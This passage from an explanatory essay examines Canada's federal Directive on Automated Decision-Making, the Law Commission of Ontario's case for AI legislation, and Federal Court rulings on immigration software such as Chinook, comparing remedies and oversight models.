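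Comparing the register with the published AIAs would not give a compliance rate. Some of the AI on the register is no longer in use, and some may be too old for the Directive to cover or play no part in administrative decisions. The Directive also covers simple rule-based software that may not count as AI. A useful register would show whether the Directive applies to each system and link to the AIA if it does.

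In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada promised a more detailed register, which should cover how a system uses data, how developers trained the model and what measures are in place against bias. This would meet much of the LCO's request. The second version is due by the end of 2026. In December 2025 the government recorded the work as not started, but according to a later update to the plan, it consulted the public between January and March 2026.

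### The LCO's own assessment

In 2024 the LCO and the Ontario Human Rights Commission produced a human rights assessment for AI, with contributions from the Canadian Human Rights Commission. Lindsay and Thomas (2025), in *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Backgrounder*, described it as the first based specifically on Canadian human rights law. During their consultations they had found that inexperience with that law was widespread and that many organizations were relying on foreign laws or international ethics guidelines.

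The federal AIA covers many kinds of risk, from privacy to damage to ecosystems, but only for federal systems involved in administrative decisions. Any public or private organization, including a bank or a local police service, can use the LCO's tool, which covers only human rights. The tool is also meant to be used more often. Lindsay and Thomas recommended considering human rights when the idea for a system first comes up, before outsiders get access to it, within 90 days of a material change and once a year after that. Under the AIA, departments choose their own schedule for routine reviews. Use of the LCO's tool is voluntary, which is a large disadvantage.

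Lindsay and Thomas warned that the two kinds of assessment do not create accountability "by themselves". An assessment may lead an organization to change its practice, but does not oblige it to. An organization can also complete one to justify a decision it has already made. Even an assessment done in good faith goes out of date as the system and its data change.

Thomas and the Commission accepted self-evaluation for low-risk systems but wanted an external evaluation of high-risk ones, or at least an external review of the assessment. They doubted the independence of the growing industry of compliance firms, so they also wanted some government oversight. The federal Directive, by contrast, allows a department to hire a vendor as its peer reviewer.

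Some of the people Lindsay and Thomas consulted thought the demands on assessors were already too high. Many said it was impractical to involve every kind of expert and community member in each assessment. Private companies also worried that requiring organizations to disclose the risks they find would discourage them from looking. The LCO accepted that disclosure rules should differ between the public and private sectors, but did not accept that assessment should remain voluntary. Lindsay and Thomas wanted federal and provincial statutes to require human rights assessments, with policies and standards setting out the details.

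## Legal force, remedies and the case for legislation

The LCO wanted impact assessments written into statute because the Directive binds departments but gives nobody outside government a way to enforce it. The LCO's case for legislation depends on how much this matters in practice and how far the courts already make up for it.

### What happens when a department ignores the Directive

Under the Directive's 2023 text, the Treasury Board can respond to a department that skips its AIA with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Board considers appropriate. A separate compliance framework sets out consequences for institutions and individual officials. These sanctions are internal, and at the time of the third review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had not disciplined anyone.

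For the fourth review, the Government of Canada proposed that the responsible Assistant Deputy Minister approve a summary of how each system meets the Directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. This would at least put a senior official's name to the claim of compliance, but one part of the government would still be reporting to another.

A person refused by the system plays no part in any of this. Teresa Scassa, whose analysis Thomas and colleagues adopted, wrote that directives "do not create actionable rights for individuals or organizations". An actionable right is one that a person can enforce in court or before a tribunal. The Directive does oblige departments to give clients "any applicable recourse options", but departments only have to tell clients about appeals that exist under some other law, and don't have to offer an appeal if there is none.

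The Directive requires a human to make the final decision at Level III. If a Level III system refuses someone a benefit without that human decision, the applicant cannot sue the department for breaking the Directive, but can ask the Federal Court for judicial review. A judge then considers whether the decision was reasonable and the process fair, and can set the decision aside if not. Judicial review is available whether or not the department used software. The breach might help the applicant, because Canadian courts sometimes hold a government to a procedure it has publicly promised. But the applicant would have to persuade a judge to do so, whereas a statute could settle the point in advance.

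### What the Federal Court has done

Judicial review can work well against a questionable system. In *Barre* (2022), a decision-maker had taken away two people's refugee status after the government compared their photographs with those of Kenyan students. The two objected that officials had probably used facial recognition, which is notoriously unreliable for Black women. The Federal Court quashed the decision, mainly because the decision-maker had not given adequate reasons for refusing to look into this. In *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, the administrative law scholar Paul Daly says judicial review operated as it should in this case.

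Most of the other cases concern Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that helps immigration officers to view applications and draft reasons. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, reviewed five of them, and in their account none turned on the Directive. The judges asked the same questions as they would about a decision made with pen and paper:

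- In *Haghshenas* (2023), the applicant argued that artificial intelligence had produced the refusal of a work permit. The court found that an officer had made the decision. According to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, the judge added that making the use of AI decisive "would elevate process over substance".
- In *Raja* (2023), the applicant lost for want of evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss anything important.
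- In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook. The applicant won because the reasons were illogical.
- In *Khosravi* (2023), the applicant won because the officer had not properly considered a detailed study plan. The judge did not find that Chinook was to blame, but warned that a tool that gives officers a truncated view of a file could lead to unreasonable decisions.

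The fifth case, the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), shows that an applicant can win and still learn little about the software. Fatemah Mehrara had run a production business in Iran until the pandemic halted it, and wanted to study management in Canada before starting again. An officer using Chinook refused her study permit. Mehrara filed a 1,105-page affidavit about the technology by William Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches automation. She argued that the record was incomplete because the department did not keep the material Chinook generated. She also asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that officers had considered all the evidence.

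Justice Battista rejected both arguments and gave no weight to the argumentative parts of the affidavit. Mehrara still won because the officer had called the study plan illogical without addressing the evidence for it. The judge needed only that evidence and the officer's reasons to decide the case. He warned that systematically deleting Chinook's output might not be best practice but did not order the department to stop.

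Challenging the software itself may be getting harder. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that a 2025 case, *Pjetracaj*, points towards a new standard under which applicants need "clear evidence" that AI made a decision unfair. This standard would be hard to meet for applicants who cannot see the system.

The Directive might not have helped in the Chinook cases, because Chinook dates from 2018 and may be exempt as an older system. The immigration department also maintains that Chinook neither makes nor recommends decisions, but that would not necessarily exclude it, since the Directive can cover software that only summarizes a file.

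Judicial review also has inherent limits. Daly points out that applicants whom a system approves have no reason to sue, so a bias in favour of some groups may never reach a judge. The court normally sees only what was in front of the decision-maker, which rarely includes information about how the software works. And the duty of fairness does not yet apply when a regulator merely opens a file on someone. According to the federal guide, the Directive does apply at this stage, so the person under investigation may benefit from its safeguards but has no way to enforce them.

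### The Law Commission's argument for a statute

In 2021, Thomas and colleagues began their argument with ethical guidelines, which many governments and technology companies preferred to law. The LCO objected, as it did to the European assessment list, that such guidelines are vague and voluntary, and that a government usually faces no penalty for ignoring them. Critics call adopting such guidelines without firmer rules "ethics washing".

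The Directive is much better, but the Treasury Board can amend it without Parliament's approval. So far the Board has mostly used this power to strengthen the rules, as it did in 2023. A later Board could reverse those changes just as easily. The LCO argued that under a statute, any change to the basic framework would have to go through the legislature.

The LCO then used the Loomis case to argue that people could not rely on lawsuits instead. To challenge the COMPAS score properly, Loomis would have had to find out whether the tool's historical data were accurate, whether it weighted each factor correctly, which communities bore the burden of its errors, and whether education or employment was standing in for race. He would have had to do this at a sentencing hearing, after pleading guilty. The LCO thought it "inconceivable" that any criminal defendant could manage it, particularly one relying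 on legal aid. It accepted that litigation was necessary for individual cases but considered it insufficient for systemic faults.

*Mehrara* supports this, although it came three years later and concerned a study permit instead of a prison sentence. The applicants had an expert and more than a thousand pages of evidence, but they won on the officer's reasoning and changed nothing about the software. The comparison is imperfect because Chinook is a far simpler tool than COMPAS. A case about a system that scores applicants might lead a judge to ask harder questions, as *Barre* did, but the applicant would first have to know about the score.

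In *Fair Process*, a master's thesis, Tao (2025) has since reached a similar conclusion about immigration. Tao argues that the courts are struggling to review automated decisions because they do not understand how those decisions were made. Tao recommends adding procedural protections to the immigration statute so that the department gets more decisions right the first time.

### Washington's bill and the mixed model

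For an example of what a statute could do, the LCO looked to Washington State's House Bill 1655. The bill covered all of the state's automated decision systems, whatever their risk. Thomas and colleagues were most interested in three remedies:

- Anyone could appeal a decision that such a system had made or informed, and a human could reverse it.
- If the decision affected a legal right, duty or privilege, the agency had to suspend it immediately.
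- A person whom a serious breach of the law had injured could sue the agency. A court could then order it to restore a benefit, among other things.

The difference would be greatest for someone living on a benefit that software has just cut off. Under the Directive, the department must say how to challenge the decision, but the person may have to live without the money in the meantime. Under the Washington bill, the suspension would presumably have kept the payments coming during the appeal. This would have cost the state money whenever the software was right. That is a real objection in fraud cases, though the LCO did not discuss it. The bill never became law, so there is no evidence of whether agencies could have coped.

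The LCO favoured a mixed model in which legislation provides the foundation and other instruments fill in the detail. "Hard law" means binding statutes and regulations, while "soft law" means guidelines, policies and standards that courts do not directly enforce. The LCO placed the Directive between a voluntary guideline and a statute.

If a department used a system to score benefit claims for fraud, a general statute would require it to disclose the system, assess its impact and give claimants a remedy. Rules for that department might specify when an officer must review a claim personally. A technical standard would explain how to test the scores for racial bias, an area where the LCO wanted standards as a priority. If researchers found a better test, the government could update the standard without returning to Parliament. The LCO called its outline "very preliminary" and offered it only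 for discussion. It left open which duties belonged at each level, probably the hardest question for anyone drafting the law.

### The case against legislating

The best argument against a statute is that it will soon be out of date. Daly calls hard law "static law" and considers it poorly suited to something as changeable as the government's use of technology. Even a good general code needs additions its drafters did not foresee, and a bad one can lock departments into requirements that technology has made obsolete.

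A statute does not guarantee strong protection either. Daly cites the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it may not apply when a system advises a human official. Member states can also authorize exceptions if they provide suitable safeguards. The Canadian Directive is legally weak, but it covers systems that only assist officials.

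The federal government responds to changing technology by reviewing the Directive regularly. The 2021 text planned a review every six months, and the 2023 version changed this to every two years. These reviews have improved the Directive. The third led the Treasury Board to close the gap for systems that only produce scores, two years after the LCO had complained about it. Parliament has been slower. While the Directive improved, the government's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), introduced in June 2022, died in January 2025 without becoming law.

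Daly argues that the Directive gives up strong enforcement for flexibility, and that its general wording suits no program especially well. Daly goes too far in calling it non-binding and without sanctions, since departments must comply and the Board can penalize them, but is right that the public cannot enforce it. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post about *Mehrara* on Daly's blog, Administrative Law Matters, advises sceptics of government automation to put their efforts into access-to-information requests and statutory reform. Daly also favours a specialized watchdog.

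The Law Commission of Ontario replies in its October 2025 submission that legislation "should not be too prescriptive or detailed". The statute would set principles and objectives and leave the operational details to regulations, directives and guidelines. This deals with much of Daly's objection, because a list of approved testing methods might be obsolete in two years, but a right to appeal to a human being does not depend on the kind of software used.

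Legislation doesn't solve the whole problem. A statute that contains only principles may give a refused applicant little more to enforce than the Directive does, and a government can postpone the regulations that would make those principles specific. The LCO knew this problem well, because it had just spent much of 2024 objecting that an Ontario bill left too much to regulations.

### Two attempts at legislation

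AIDA would not have solved the problem of enforcement against federal departments even if Parliament had passed it. According to the Law Commission of Ontario, it would have applied to public sector systems only indirectly. It included a commissioner to enforce it, but as first drafted it left "high-impact" systems to be defined in regulations. In November 2023 the minister promised amendments naming seven classes of such systems, including those that help decide whom to hire or who receives a service.

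In May 2024, Ontario introduced Bill 194, which covered cyber security and AI. Its AI provisions took up three sections and a page and a half. In *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment, law commission says* (Burns, 2024), Thomas said the bill fell short of the province's own principles. Thomas said it was right to mention privacy, but that public systems also had to "keep human rights principles in mind". Ryan Fritsch of the LCO objected that the bill left the important rules to regulations, which the provincial cabinet can approve without direct oversight by the legislature.

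The Law Commission of Ontario's June 2024 submission, *Bill 194*, compared the bill with Ontario's published promises. The province had guaranteed "the right processes" for challenging decisions made with AI, but the bill did not require an explanation of those decisions or a way to challenge them. It also left out police, courts and tribunals. The LCO did not accept that regulations could fix these omissions later, because the bill did not oblige the government to write any regulations.

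In November the Law Commission of Ontario's second *Bill 194* (2024) submission, for which Thomas and Lindsay were the project leads, proposed wording for a better law, much of it taken from the Directive. The draft made the Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of a program responsible for compliance, in almost the same words as the federal text, and required a provincial register to include the kinds of documents that federal departments publish at Levels III and IV. It also added provisions that a directive cannot easily include. An AI Commissioner would report to the legislature instead of the government, and a panel with one member from each recognized party would have to agree unanimously on the candidate. The commissioner would publicly review the Act within two years, an idea borrowed from the best feature of the federal approach. The Act would also apply to existing high-risk systems.

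But the draft was surprisingly weak on remedies. It required public bodies to notify people of "their right to contest" a decision, but none of the clauses the LCO drafted created that right. It also had no equivalent of Washington's suspension of decisions or right to sue. The LCO left the risk categories to regulations, but specified what they had to take into account.

The legislature passed the bill, and the AI provisions became part of the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024. A year later the Law Commission of Ontario complained that the Act still omitted criminal justice and had no provisions on human rights, public registers, risk categories or impact assessments. The government had evidently not adopted the Commission's main proposed amendments.

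### The October 2025 proposal

In its October 2025 submission to Ottawa, the LCO recommended a statute for AI in the federal public service and federal agencies. The statute could later serve as a model for private companies. The LCO presented it partly as a way to earn public trust, citing a KPMG study in which only 34% of Canadians trusted AI systems. That figure shows a lack of trust, but it doesn't show that a statute would increase it.

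The proposal has nine elements, most of which build on something the Directive already does:

| Element of the proposed statute | Nearest equivalent in the Directive |
|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure, including a public register, with more detail for riskier systems | Published AIAs, notice and explanations, but no duty to keep a register |
| An explicit commitment to human rights, privacy and procedural fairness | Procedural fairness as an expected result, and compliance with privacy law |
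| Criteria for authorized, high-risk and prohibited systems | Four impact levels, with no list of prohibited systems |
| Mandatory impact assessments | The AIA |
| A duty to measure, correct and audit bias | Bias testing before launch and monitoring of outcomes |
| Regular audits and evaluations, with independent reviews of high-risk systems | Peer review before launch, from Level II |
| Remedies against individual decisions and against systems as a whole | Information about existing recourse |
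| Public engagement, especially with the communities most affected | Questions about consultation in the AIA |
| Independent oversight of particular systems and of government AI generally | Supervision by the Treasury Board and its Secretariat |

For several of these elements, a statute would mainly make an existing practice harder to abandon. Remedies and independent oversight would make the most difference to the public. A right to challenge a whole system would be especially valuable, because a court or tribunal could then consider the questions that Loomis could not realistically have litigated and that *Mehrara* largely did not address.

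Remedies and oversight are among the least developed parts of the proposal. The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) did not specify who could bring a challenge, which body would hear it, or whether the government would have to suspend a decision in the meantime. Thomas and colleagues had admitted in 2021 that they were unsure who should be responsible for oversight, given that privacy and human rights commissioners already existed. The 2025 submission pointed to AIDA's commissioner and to foreign examples without choosing a design. A federal drafter would find more help with oversight in the LCO's Ontario amendments, and with remedies in the Washington bill.

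The LCO left the list of prohibited systems to a public consultation, which it recommended separately. That seems reasonable, because police forces, civil liberties groups and the public are likely to disagree about what belongs on the list. It also means the proposal was a plan for a statute, with much of the hardest drafting still to do.

In 2026 federal departments were still working under the Directive. The Secretariat issued a new version of the AIA in May. In July Karas and Asadi reported that the Federal Court still judged software-assisted decisions by the ordinary rules of administrative law. The 2023 text of the Directive makes the Chief Information Officer of Canada, an official in the Secretariat, responsible for the AIA and for guidance to departments. The government could move those duties to another agency, but a refused applicant would still have no right to enforce the Directive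 unless Parliament created one.
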